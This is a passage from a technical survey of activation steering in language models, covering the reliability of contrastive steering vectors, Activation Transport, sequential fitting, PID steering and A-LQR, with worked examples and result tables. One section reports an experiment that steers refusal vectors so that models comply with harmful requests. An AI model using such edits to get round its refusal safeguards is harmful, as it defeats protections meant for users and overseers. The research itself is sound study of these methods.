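*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) instead varies the training prompts and keeps the test format fixed. It uses Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind, with 250 questions for fitting and 500 for testing. It compares seven types of training prompt. The original CAA prompt ends with an answer letter filled in, and the other six add an instruction, five worked examples or both, with or without the filled-in letter.

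At a strength of 1, every prompt type raised $m$ on average, and none was clearly best. Each also lowered $m$ on 29% to 43% of the test questions. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer follow-up, breaks these results down. On the six most steerable datasets, steering raised $m$ by an average of 2.1 to 3.2, depending on the prompt type, which multiplies the odds by roughly 8 to 23. But it lowered $m$ on 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions in those datasets.

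Vectors from different prompt types often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but they tended to succeed on the same datasets. Agreement on individual questions was much more mixed, and for some pairs of prompt types the correlation was negative. So whether a question is anti-steerable depends partly on the vector used.

### What predicts success

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict a larger effect and fewer reversals. One is how well the individual differences that CAA averages agree in direction. The average represents them well when they point in similar directions, but otherwise they largely cancel.

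The follow-up divides the average length of the differences by the length of their average. This ratio is always at least 1, and it was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences had equal length, their mean cosine similarity to the steering vector would be one divided by the ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and under 0.25 for the least steerable. The spread of lengths relative to the average was similar in both groups, so the problem in the least steerable datasets seems to be that the differences point in less consistent directions.

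The other predictor is how well the two classes separate along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues project every activation onto that line and compute

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu_\pm$ and $\sigma_\pm$ are the means and standard deviations of the projected classes. In easily steered datasets the two classes form separate clusters. In the others they overlap, so a shift equal to the gap between the averages is too small for some activations and too large for others.

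It is unclear whether either property causes steering to succeed. Instructions in the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better. This is probably because every pair then contains the same two contrasting instructions, which add the same difference each time, however the model processes the question. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Braun notes that the fixed test format may have favoured vectors from the original type of prompt.

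Braun also tried projections that a classifier had chosen to separate the classes. The classes barely overlapped on these projections, even in the datasets where steering worked poorly. This is weak evidence for a usable direction, because with 1,000 activations of 4,096 coordinates each, some direction will separate almost any two groups of training examples.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) counts steering as successful when the target becomes the model's most likely next token, and it reports more than one type of failure. In the most common type, which covers 30% to 90% of failed prompts, the activations projected negatively onto the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model doesn't encode the concept for those prompts. Another 10% to 35% of failed prompts looked just like successes, except that the correct token ranked second to fifth. A measure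 such as the change in $m$ might well count these near misses as successes.

### Other models and other kinds of text

Tan and colleagues found that the datasets that steered well in Llama mostly steered well in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on the changed ones. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested methods other than CAA on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found large differences between models. Two of these methods, function vectors and task vectors, edit activations so that a model performs a task, such as naming a country's capital, without seeing examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads. A task vector is an activation taken from a prompt that contains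 examples, and it replaces the model's activation at one layer.

The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs in which each method reached a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, after a search over settings | 76 | 52 | 28 |
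| Task vector | 69 | 35 | 16 |

These are best-case figures, since Da Silva and colleagues used the best layer for each combination. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond to steering at any layer. No difference in architecture explained the pattern.

The third method, DoLa, contrasts the token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one, without changing activations. It raised the original Llama 7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 26% to 32%. Of the other nine models, only Pythia improved, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%.

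The two studies don't necessarily conflict. They used different methods and tasks, and a rank correlation between models can be high even when one model responds much more strongly than the other. But Tan and colleagues' main results come from two models, and *Steering off Course* gives a reason not to assume that settings found on one model will work on another.

Multiple-choice answers are also a narrow test. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, steered the writing style of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 36 vectors. To make each vector, they had the model answer everyday questions with and without a style and took the difference between the average activations. They then chose each vector's layer and strength using questions of the same kind, requiring the text to stay coherent.

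Styles that affect a whole response, such as bullet points, a formal tone or a step-by-step structure, worked best in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences were among the worst. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the successful styles resemble what models already tend to write, while a style like rhyme matters only at particular points in the text.

They then used the same vectors and settings for summaries and emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. Section headings and second-person narration transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became considerably stronger. One language model graded the everyday answers from 0 to 100, and another graded the summaries and emails from $-2$ to 2 with a different prompt, so some of these differences may come from the scoring rather than the text.

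Combining two vectors lowered the average expression of each style by at least 15 points out of 100 under every method of combination. Applying the vectors at different layers gave coherence scores of 41 for Qwen and 48 for Llama. Scaling both to the same length and adding their average at layer 20 gave 76 and 88, with similar style scores. The difference in coherence would be consistent with separately fitted vectors interfering across layers, but the methods also differed in total strength.

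### How much of the failure comes from the data

If the differences between training examples cancel, better examples might give a better vector from the same calculation. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested this for refusal in *Genesis Steering*. They changed only the source of the examples, keeping the difference of means, the layer and the number of examples fixed. They hypothesized that a model's own fine-tuning data, which taught it when to refuse, would give the best vector.

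The experiments used 128 refusals and 128 compliant responses from each of seven datasets to try to make models comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. The main model was Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data are public. The comparison model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, comes from the same base model but isn't known to have trained on any of the seven datasets.

Bodin and colleagues also call their score steerability, but they measure it as a share of prompts rather than a slope. A prompt counts if at least one of the tested strengths produced the intended response without breaking the text, and the share is averaged over the two directions.

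| Source of the vector | In Tülu's fine-tuning data | Score on Tülu | Score on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot | yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, examples left out of fine-tuning | no | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | no | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | no | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | no | 0.730 | 0.667 |

On Tülu, the vectors from its own fine-tuning data averaged 0.957 and the others 0.891. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but a more likely explanation is that these three fine-tuning datasets show the difference between refusing and complying well, whichever model one steers. They had a larger advantage on Llama (0.090) than on Tülu (0.066), and the CoCoNot examples that Tülu had never seen worked as well as those it had trained on. Most of the gap on Tülu also comes from one weak dataset, Do-Not-Answer,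 and shrinks to 0.012 without it.

Bodin and colleagues also tried to find suitable examples when the fine-tuning data are secret. They ranked examples by scores that estimate whether a model has trained on them, and built vectors from the top 128 in each class. These vectors beat vectors built from randomly chosen examples by only 0.009 to 0.014 on Tülu, and did worse than them by 0.058 to 0.454 on Llama.

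The choice of dataset clearly matters, since the same calculation gave scores on Tülu from 0.730 to 0.990 depending on the dataset. It is uncertain how far this applies to the failures in the multiple-choice tests, because a single direction can control refusal well, and choosing the best strength for each prompt hides reversals that would appear at a fixed strength. Braun and colleagues changed the training prompts for 36 behaviours and gained little, although they kept the underlying questions.

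### What a different objective could change

These studies mostly change the prompt, the data or the model, and keep the difference-of-means method. They can show that this method often fails, but they don't compare it with another objective. A short calculation helps identify which failures another objective might fix.

For a small vector $v$, the change in the model's leaning on prompt $i$ is approximately

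$$\Delta m_i \approx \alpha\, g_i^{\top} v,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the activation, meaning the direction in which a small edit would raise $m$ fastest. With a positive strength, the prompt goes the wrong way when $g_i^{\top} v$ is negative. The difference of means uses only the activations at the chosen layer and never looks at $g_i$. An output loss does, since backpropagation computes exactly this kind of gradient. It could therefore find a vector that works on prompts where the difference of means fails, with the same data and at the same layer.

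Success on the training prompts would be weak evidence that a vector will work on new ones, though. With 250 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, some vector almost always makes every $g_i^{\top} v$ positive, even if the prompts have nothing useful in common. On new prompts, the gradients may point in conflicting directions. If they do, no fixed vector can move all of those prompts correctly, whichever loss produced it, and the edit has to depend on the activation.

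Braun favours this second explanation and argues that adding a constant is too simple for behaviours without a consistent direction. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, because they vary neither the form of the edit nor the way it is fitted. Distinguishing the two explanations would require training a fixed vector on the model's output, using the same questions, and then counting reversals on new ones.

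The results are even weaker evidence about fitting several layers together, since nearly all of them come from edits at a single layer. They do matter for claims that a global objective generalises better, because many CAA failures already occur on fresh questions from the fitting distribution. A new method that does better on changed prompts may fit the behaviour better on all prompts, so a fair test needs results on both kinds of prompt, using the same training data.

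## Activation Transport, fitted from the first layer to the last

Rodríguez and colleagues introduced Activation Transport (AcT) in 2024. Unlike CAA and ITI, it uses maps that can rescale activations as well as shift them, and it fits these maps in sequence rather than independently.

### Optimal transport in one dimension

Optimal transport turns one distribution into another while moving values as little as possible overall. AcT applies it to each coordinate of the activation separately. It first averages the coordinate over all the tokens in a text, so each text contributes one number. This gives a list of source values and a list of target values for each coordinate, and toxic sentences don't have to be paired with specific harmless ones.

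In one dimension the cheapest plan is to sort both lists and match them in order, smallest with smallest. Suppose the source values are 0 and 2, the target values are 1 and 5, and the cost is the squared distance. Moving 0 to 1 and 2 to 5 costs $1 + 9 = 10$. Swapping the destinations costs $25 + 1 = 26$. In general, for $a_1 \le a_2$ and $b_1 \le b_2$, the swap costs an extra

$$2(a_2 - a_1)(b_2 - b_1),$$

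which is never negative. Any plan that crosses two values can therefore be uncrossed at no extra cost.

For whole distributions, the same rule is $T^*(a) = Q(F(a))$, where $F(a)$ is the share of source values at or below $a$, and $Q$ returns the target value with the same share of target values at or below it. The rule maps the source median to the target median, and the source's 90th percentile to the target's.

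In one test on Gemma2-2B, maps fitted on the last token alone left 0.47% of outputs toxic, compared with 0.70% for maps fitted on averages over tokens. But the last-token maps lowered MMLU accuracy more, from 53.1% without steering to 48.5%, while maps fitted on averages lowered it to 51.9%.

### The affine maps

Storing the exact map would mean keeping two full distributions for every coordinate, and Gemma2-2B has about 120,000 coordinates at its 52 normalisation layers. Linear-AcT instead fits a straight line $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$ through the matched pairs by least squares. Write $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$ for the sorted values, $m_a$ and $m_b$ for their means, and a tilde for a value with its mean subtracted. Then

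$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}\,\tilde b_{(i)}}{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}^{\,2}}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega m_a .$$

In the example, the centred source values are $-1$ and $1$ and the centred target values are $-2$ and $2$. The slope is $4/2 = 2$, the intercept is $3 - 2 = 1$, and the map $2a + 1$ sends 0 and 2 exactly to 1 and 5.

The preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues has the squared target values in the denominator, which appears to be a slip, and the conference version has the source values instead. The preprint's formula would give a slope of $4/8 = 0.5$ and send 0 and 2 to 2.5 and 3.5.

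The slope also equals $r\,s_b/s_a$, where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the standard deviations of the two lists and $r$ is the correlation between them after sorting. If the distributions have the same shape, $r$ is 1 and the steered values have the same spread as the target. If the target has two humps and the source has one, $r$ is lower and no straight line fits well. Rodríguez and colleagues accept a line because they found that activations mostly have a single hump.

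Mean-AcT is the simpler version, with the slope fixed at 1. It adds $m_b - m_a$, a difference of means like the one CAA adds. In the example it adds 2, which gives 2 and 4. Their average is right, but they are too close together.

Linear-AcT's fitted slope helped little. On Gemma2-2B, the toxicity classifier flagged 0.54% of outputs with Mean-AcT and 0.56% with Linear-AcT, and Mean-AcT raised Wikipedia perplexity less. Linear-AcT did slightly better on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Gemma2-2B's accuracy rose from 21.1% to 25.1% with Mean-AcT and 26.0% with Linear-AcT, while Llama3-8B's rose from 25.5% to 32.9% and 33.2%, respectively.

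### A strength between 0 and 1

AcT sets the steering strength through $\lambda$ in the blend $(1-\lambda)a + \lambda T(a)$. If $T$ maps the source value 2 to 5, then $\lambda = 0.5$ moves it halfway, to 3.5. At $\lambda = 1$, the source values match the target distribution as closely as a linear map can bring them. An operator can set $\lambda$ above 1, but nothing in the fit supports doing so.

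For Mean-AcT, the blend simplifies to $a + \lambda(m_b - m_a)$, the formula for an ordinary steering vector, so the blend by itself doesn't make the strength of a shift any easier to choose. A map that fits the target well could make it easier.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested this by steering Gemma2-2B towards seven concepts, such as football and clouds, at many strengths. Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, where the concept appeared in a median of 87% of the generated sentences, as judged by a language model. Above 1, the concept appeared less often and the text quickly got worse. Mean-AcT peaked at about 2.5. ITI reached a similar result at about 5, though its best strength for toxicity was 8 on the same model and 3 on Llama3-8B.

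A strength of 1 was also best for reducing toxicity at three sites in Gemma2-2B. At the MLP layers of Llama3-8B, however, Linear-AcT had to run at a strength of 0.8 to keep the rise in perplexity below one point, and MMLU accuracy still fell from 65.3% to 61.9%.

### Fitting in sequence: a worked example

Sequential fitting works as follows:

1. Fit the map at the first site from the source and target activations there.
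2. Put that map in place and run the source texts on to the next site.
3. Fit the second map from these steered source activations to the target activations of the unsteered model.
4. Repeat for each later site.

Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that fitting the maps from the first layer to the last doubles the compute needed to collect activations, because each layer needs one pass to fit its map and another to apply it.

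To see what the order changes, take the source values 0 and 2 and the target values 1 and 5 again, and suppose the next layer squares its input. The first map is $2a + 1$. In the unsteered model, the second site has source values 0 and 4 and target values 1 and 25, so an independent fit there gives $6a + 1$.

When both maps run together, the first sends 0 and 2 to 1 and 5, and the next layer squares these to 1 and 25, which are already the target values. The independently fitted map $6a + 1$ then sends them to 7 and 151. In a sequential fit, 1 and 25 are both the inputs and the targets, so the second map is the identity.

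Mean-AcT does less well on this example even when fitted sequentially. Its first shift gives 2 and 4, which the next layer squares to 4 and 16. Their average is 10 and the target average is 13, so the second map adds 3 and the values end at 7 and 19. Sequential fitting corrects the average, but a shift can't widen the gap between the values from 12 to 24.

The example works only if the target texts are unsteered. But the 2024 paper's formal definition of sequential fitting also passes the target activations through the earlier maps. Taken literally, this definition would turn the targets 1 and 5 into 3 and 11, which become 9 and 121 at the second site. The second map would then move the correct values 1 and 25 to 9 and 121. This is probably unintended. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025), which adds feedback terms to correct error across layers,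 describes sequential Mean-AcT with only the source texts steered.

### How much the order matters in practice

Rodríguez and colleagues compared independent and sequential fitting on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the percentage of outputs that the classifier flagged as toxic, with the reported deviation, and the perplexity on Wikipedia. Without steering, Gemma2-2B had a toxicity of 4.08% and a perplexity of 13.98, and Llama3-8B had a toxicity of 5.80% and a perplexity of 9.06.

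| Model and site | Map | Toxicity, independent (%) | Toxicity, sequential (%) | Perplexity, independent / sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, attention output | Mean-AcT | 1.12 ± 0.35 | 1.06 ± 0.17 | 13.90 / 14.08 |
| Gemma2-2B, attention output | Linear-AcT | 0.97 ± 0.39 | 0.90 ± 0.33 | 14.04 / 14.21 |
| Gemma2-2B, after normalisation | Mean-AcT | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.44 | 14.11 / 14.21 |
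| Gemma2-2B, after normalisation | Linear-AcT | 0.65 ± 0.17 | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 14.54 / 14.79 |
| Llama3-8B, attention output | Mean-AcT | 1.40 ± 0.29 | 1.38 ± 0.17 | 9.35 / 9.56 |
| Llama3-8B, attention output | Linear-AcT | 1.38 ± 0.24 | 1.35 ± 0.39 | 9.38 / 9.56 |

The gains from sequential fitting are small compared with the deviations. For Linear-AcT after Gemma's normalisation layers, toxicity falls from 0.65% with independent maps to 0.56% with sequential ones, a drop of about one text in a thousand. If the deviations are standard deviations over five runs, the standard error of that difference is about 0.12 percentage points, more than the difference itself. The Gemma comparison also uses different strengths, 0.9 for the independent maps and 1 for the sequential ones. On Llama3-8B the gain is 0.03 points with a standard error of about 0.2, and toxicity as judged by a language model was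 slightly higher with sequential fitting, at 6.68% against 6.55%.

Sequential fitting does better in all six rows, which suggests a small real effect. But its perplexity is also higher in all six, so sequential maps may just be a slightly stronger edit. A fair test would compare the two methods at equal perplexity.

The independent maps did less damage than the sequential ones, which suggests that overshoot isn't the main problem here. If it were, the independent maps should have done more damage, as in the worked example. Overshoot probably matters less because, at both sites, the maps edit what a layer adds to the residual stream, and corrections build up less there than in the stream itself. Later layers may even counteract an early edit, like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found. Independent maps would then leave part of the gap open, and sequential maps would make stronger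 edits to close it.

Nguyen and colleagues reran both versions of AcT with ten runs each and found a clearer benefit for Mean-AcT. Sequential fitting lowered its toxicity from 1.12% to 0.68% on Gemma2-2B and from 1.78% to 1.21% on Llama3-8B, and these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. For Linear-AcT, toxicity measured by the classifier barely changed on Gemma2-2B, from 0.95% to 1.00%, and fell modestly on Llama3-8B, from 1.87% to 1.68%. Toxicity measured by the judge, however, fell from 5.4% to 4.1% on Gemma2-2B. Perplexity on Wikipedia was again higher with sequential fitting in every case.

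A third comparison uses the residual stream, where overshoot should be worse. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) steered five models towards six personas with difference-of-means vectors at two or three layers. It compared computing all the vectors from the unsteered model with adding one vector at a time and recomputing the next from the steered model. Across five ways of choosing layers, recomputing gave a higher probability of the target answer in only 18 of 50 averages.

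This is weak evidence against sequential fitting as AcT does it. The recomputing version also chose its layers again each round, so the two versions often steered different layers, and not necessarily from first to last. It appears to run both kinds of example through the steered model. A shift that moves both groups equally leaves the gap between them roughly unchanged, so the next vector still has nearly its full length. The score also measures only the probability of the target answer, which a vector that overshoots can raise further.

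None of the three comparisons tests whether the order of fitting matters more on unfamiliar prompts. The toxicity experiments use one prompt collection, and the persona experiments use held-out questions of the same kind. These experiments show that sequential fitting can help on such prompts, sometimes by very little, but not that it makes steering more robust.

### Leaving unfamiliar values alone

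AcT has a separate safeguard for activations unlike the fitting data. Its maps are fitted on a few hundred texts, so they are least reliable at extreme values. Each map acts only on values within a range called the transport support and leaves other values unchanged. When the aim is to suppress something, this range by default runs from the smallest to the largest source value.

In the worked example, the range runs from 0 to 2. The map $2a + 1$ would send an unusual value of 10 to 21, but the restriction leaves it at 10. The restriction matters most when the source values are more tightly bunched than the target values, because the slope is then above 1 and the map pushes outliers further out. Rodríguez and colleagues say that slopes above 1 are typical when the aim is to remove a behaviour. When they wanted to add a concept, they let the maps act on every value.

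They checked this choice on Gemma2-2B by widening the range in steps, from the middle fifth of the source values to all of them, and then removing the limit. For Linear-AcT, the full observed range reduced toxicity most among the settings that raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than one point. The narrowest range left much more toxicity, and removing the limit raised perplexity further. Since Wikipedia prose differs from the toxic sentences that supply the range, this is some evidence that the limit reduces damage on other kinds of text. The experiment didn't test whether the limit keeps steering effective on reworded prompts.

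The guard makes the map jump at the edge of the range. For example, 2 goes to 5 but 2.1 stays at 2.1, so two nearly equal activations end up far apart and in the opposite order. The guard also leaves some ordinary values unchanged. A new value from the same distribution falls outside the range of $n$ earlier ones with probability $2/(n+1)$. With 200 source texts, that is about 1%, or roughly 23 of Gemma2-2B's 2,304 coordinates at each site. The true share is probably higher, because the range comes from averages over whole texts and single tokens vary more.

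The guard also does not detect when a prompt is unrelated to the behaviour. If the activations for a question about tax law fall inside the range, AcT edits them in full. The guard checks each coordinate separately, so it misses new combinations of values that are individually within range.

### Separate coordinates

Rodríguez and colleagues list as a limitation that the method treats each coordinate separately. It can therefore miss differences in how coordinates combine. Suppose two source texts have the activations $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$, and two target texts have $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$. Each coordinate takes the values 0 and 2 in both sets, so every one-dimensional map is the identity and AcT changes nothing. But if the next layer adds the two coordinates, the source texts give 0 and 4, while both target texts give 2.

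The sequential fit at that next layer has a slope of zero and sends every value to 2. This matches the target perfectly but erases any information the coordinate carried about individual prompts. Fitting both layers under one loss, as in LinEAS, could in principle find a better solution by reversing one coordinate at the first layer with the map $2 - a$. The values at the first layer would still match, and the sums would both be 2 without a second edit. Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) write that sequential fitting only partly resolves inconsistencies between layers, and this is one way that can happen.

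Maps that treat the coordinates jointly exist. *SAKE* (2025), a method for changing what a model states about particular facts, uses

$$T(h) = A h + b, \qquad b = \mu_t - A\mu_s,$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the source and target means and $A$ is a full matrix. For normal distributions this kind of map is the exact optimal transport solution. In the example above, a matrix could turn the correlated source pair into the target pair.

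At one site of Gemma2-2B, the matrix $A$ would have about 5.3 million entries, compared with 2,304 slopes for Linear-AcT. A few hundred texts can't determine how 2,304 coordinates vary together, since 200 texts vary along at most 199 independent directions. For this reason, and because large maps would slow down generation, Rodríguez and colleagues mapped each coordinate separately. *SAKE* limits the number of parameters by mapping only the last hidden state of the last token.

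### Dependence on the fitting texts

The other limitation stated in the 2024 paper is that the maps depend entirely on the samples. Even one-dimensional slopes are uncertain when the samples are small. For bell-shaped distributions with $n$ texts in each set, the relative error in the ratio $s_b/s_a$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 7% for 200 texts and 18% for 32.

Sequential fitting can pass such errors on, because each map is fitted on activations that the earlier maps produced. The later maps can correct an error in the first slope on the fitting texts, so the match looks good at every layer. But the first map may be wrong in a different way on new texts, and then those corrections no longer work.

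More varied texts are the obvious remedy. *Steering by Influence* (2026) instead keeps the one-dimensional maps of AcT and LinEAS but gives the fitting examples different weights.

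## PID steering, which corrects error across layers

Sequential Mean-AcT bases the size of each edit only on the gap at that layer. In October 2025, Nguyen and colleagues proposed PID steering, which also uses the gaps at earlier layers. It is named after the proportional-integral-derivative controller, a standard engineering device that holds a quantity, such as a car's speed, at a set value.

### Depth as time

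A controller measures an error at each moment and applies a correction. Nguyen and colleagues treat the layers of a model as the moments. The error at layer $k$ is the gap between the average target and source activations as they arrive there:

$$e(k) = \mu_{\text{target}}(k) - \mu_{\text{source}}(k).$$

A proportional controller applies the correction $u(k) = K_p\,e(k)$, where $K_p$ is a fixed number called a gain. Adding a difference of means applies the same kind of correction, with the steering strength as the gain. This description is more accurate for Mean-AcT than for vectors fitted independently at each layer, which aren't adjusted for corrections at earlier layers.

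To first order, the error changes from one layer to the next as

$$e(k+1) \approx A(k)\,[\,e(k) - u(k)\,] + w(k).$$

Here $A(k)$ is the layer's average Jacobian, and the disturbance $w(k)$ covers what $A(k)$ leaves out. Texts differ in how far they are from the target and in how the layer transforms them, so averages that match at one layer may not match at the next. In the earlier example of a layer that squares its input, Mean-AcT matched the averages at the first site, but the averages after squaring were 10 and 13, so the disturbance was 3.

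Suppose that $A = 1$ and that $w$ is the same at every layer. Proportional control then settles at a nonzero error of $w/K_p$, called the steady-state error. The same thing happens when a car with proportional cruise control climbs a long hill. The controller adds extra throttle only while the car is below its set speed, so the car never quite regains that speed.

In Mean-AcT, this error is less serious than it sounds because it is measured before the layer's own edit. With $K_p = 1$, the edit closes the gap, so the next layer receives activations with the right average. But each layer's output has a new gap, and no edit corrects the output of the part of the model after the last intervention.

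### The three terms

PID steering computes the edit as

$$u(k) = K_p\,e(k) + K_i \sum_{j<k} e(j) + K_d\,[\,e(k) - e(k-1)\,].$$

The proportional term closes the gap at the current layer. The integral term adds up the gaps at earlier layers, so if a gap keeps reopening in the same direction, the sum grows until the edit offsets the next disturbance in advance. The derivative term weakens the edit while the gap is shrinking, which is meant to keep the correction from overshooting.

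The table follows a single coordinate that starts with an error of 4, with $A = 1$, $w = 1$ and $K_p = 1$.

| Gains | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional only | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $K_i = 0.25$ | 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| $K_i = 0.5$ | 4 | 1 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| $K_i = 0.5$, $K_d = 0.2$ | 4 | 1 | −0.4 | −1.22 | −1.14 |

In the second row, the edit at layer 2 is $1 + 0.25 \times 4 = 2$. It moves the coordinate one unit past the target, and the disturbance brings it back, so the error at layer 3 is zero. The sum is still too large, so the error becomes slightly negative before returning to zero at later layers. In control theory, this is called overshoot. A larger integral gain makes it worse, and the derivative term then reduces it.

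The derivative term doesn't always reduce overshoot. Adding $K_d = 0.2$ to the second row increases the largest overshoot from 0.25 to 0.34, because the weaker edit leaves the error positive for longer and the sum grows further. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the derivative term can't increase the first overshoot, but their proof assumes that the controllers with and without this term reach the peak with the same error and the same sum, and adding the term changes both.

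### What the stability result covers

Nguyen and colleagues use a notion called input-to-state stability. It means that the influence of the initial error dies away and that the remaining error stays within a bound set by the size of the disturbance. They assume that the disturbance is bounded, that no $A(k)$ stretches a vector by more than a factor $M$, and that each gain is one number for all coordinates and layers. Proportional control is then stable if

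$$1 - \frac{1}{M} < K_p < 1 + \frac{1}{M}.$$

With the integral term, the stated condition for stability is $q + M|K_i| < 1$, where $q < 1$ bounds the size of $(1-K_p)A(k)$. If this holds, the system also stays stable with a small enough derivative gain. The integral term removes the steady-state error completely only if $A(k)$ and $w(k)$ settle to constant values and some edit can cancel the disturbance.

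The proof for the integral term contains a sign error. Once this is corrected, the bound used in the proof grows from layer to layer for any nonzero $K_i$, so the proof doesn't establish stability. The stated condition also limits only the size of the gain, not its sign. For Gemma2-2B with $K_p = 1$, Nguyen and colleagues give a stable range for $K_i$ from −0.1355 to 0.1355, but a negative gain adds to a persistent error. In the single-coordinate example, $K_i = -0.1$ makes the error grow by about 9% per layer. The condition does guarantee stability for one coordinate with a constant positive $A$ and a positive gain.

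Stability also concerns long-run behaviour, but a language model has only a few dozen layers, so Nguyen and colleagues used a randomly initialised model with 150 layers to show it. They also tracked the error in a trained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, by taking the inner product of the error at each layer with the initial error. With proportional control alone, this value levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large negative dip, and adding the derivative term as well made the dip much smaller.

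This matches the prediction, but the inner product measures only the part of the error that still points in the original direction, so an error that had rotated by 90 degrees would count as zero.

### Toxicity and image style

PID-AcT adds integral and derivative terms to sequential Mean-AcT. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with other AcT methods in a ten-run test on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

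| Model | Method | Flagged by classifier (%) | Flagged by judge (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Unsteered | 4.17 | 13.42 | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | Mean-AcT | 0.68 ± 0.21 | 3.23 ± 0.44 | 14.92 | 51.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | PID-AcT | 0.51 ± 0.21 | 2.90 ± 0.55 | 15.22 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B | Unsteered | 5.80 | 15.00 | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Llama3-8B | Mean-AcT | 1.21 ± 0.41 | 5.09 ± 0.64 | 9.83 | 64.2 |
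| Llama3-8B | PID-AcT | 0.72 ± 0.49 | 4.36 ± 0.81 | 9.56 | 64.5 |

PID-AcT had the lowest toxicity of the methods compared. ITI was the best method outside the AcT family, with toxicity of 0.74% on Gemma2-2B and 1.60% on Llama3-8B. If the deviations are standard deviations over runs, PID-AcT's advantage over Mean-AcT on the classifier is about 1.8 standard errors on Gemma2-2B and 2.4 on Llama3-8B.

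Part of the gain may come from stronger edits, since the integral term adds to the correction as long as the errors keep the same sign. The Gemma2-2B results are consistent with this, with lower toxicity but slightly more damage. On Llama3-8B, perplexity on Wikipedia was lower than with Mean-AcT, but the perplexity of the model's own text rose from 5.71 to 6.08. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the gains on Gemma2-2B, toxicity fell sharply as the integral gain $K_i$ rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off.

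For images, they steered FLUX.1-Schnell, a text-to-image model, towards cyberpunk and steampunk styles. The source set was 2,048 image captions, and the target set was the same captions with style words added. On 512 other captions, PID-AcT produced more of the style than Mean-AcT at strengths between 0.4 and 0.8, and its images matched the captions slightly less well. Both differences could also arise if PID-AcT makes a stronger edit than Mean-AcT at the same nominal strength.

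### Fixed vectors and run-time feedback

PID steering uses feedback only during fitting, which produces one fixed vector per layer. The model adds these same vectors whatever the prompt. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) therefore calls the method effectively open-loop, meaning that nothing measured at run time changes the correction.

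Their own method, A-LQR, measures each activation as the model runs. If $v_k$ is the difference-of-means direction at layer $k$, scaled to length 1, the edit to an activation $z_k$ is

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^{\top} z_k)\,K_k v_k,$$

where $\beta_k^*$ is the desired amount of the feature. If the desired amount is 3, an activation already at 3 gets no edit, and one at 1 gets twice the edit of one at 2. A fixed vector would move all three equally.

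The matrices $K_k$ come from the linear-quadratic regulator, a classical method that minimises two penalties summed over layers, one for missing the target and one for large edits. It works backwards from the last layer, so each $K_k$ accounts for how later layers will respond. Skifstad and colleagues compute these matrices once, from the average target activations, and reuse them for every prompt. This relies on a layer's Jacobian being similar across prompts, which they found to be roughly true, though less so in the middle layers.

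The table compares A-LQR with Mean-AcT, PID-AcT and a PID controller that measures the same feature at run time. Each cell gives the percentage of toxic outputs, then the perplexity of the generated text.

| Model | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | PID-AcT | Run-time PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 / 8.9 | 0.18 / 31.9 | 1.50 / 12.7 | 0.04 / 192 | 0.04 / 11.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 / 9.0 | 0.50 / 8.7 | 0.86 / 8.2 | 0.80 / 11.7 | 0.18 / 12.3 |
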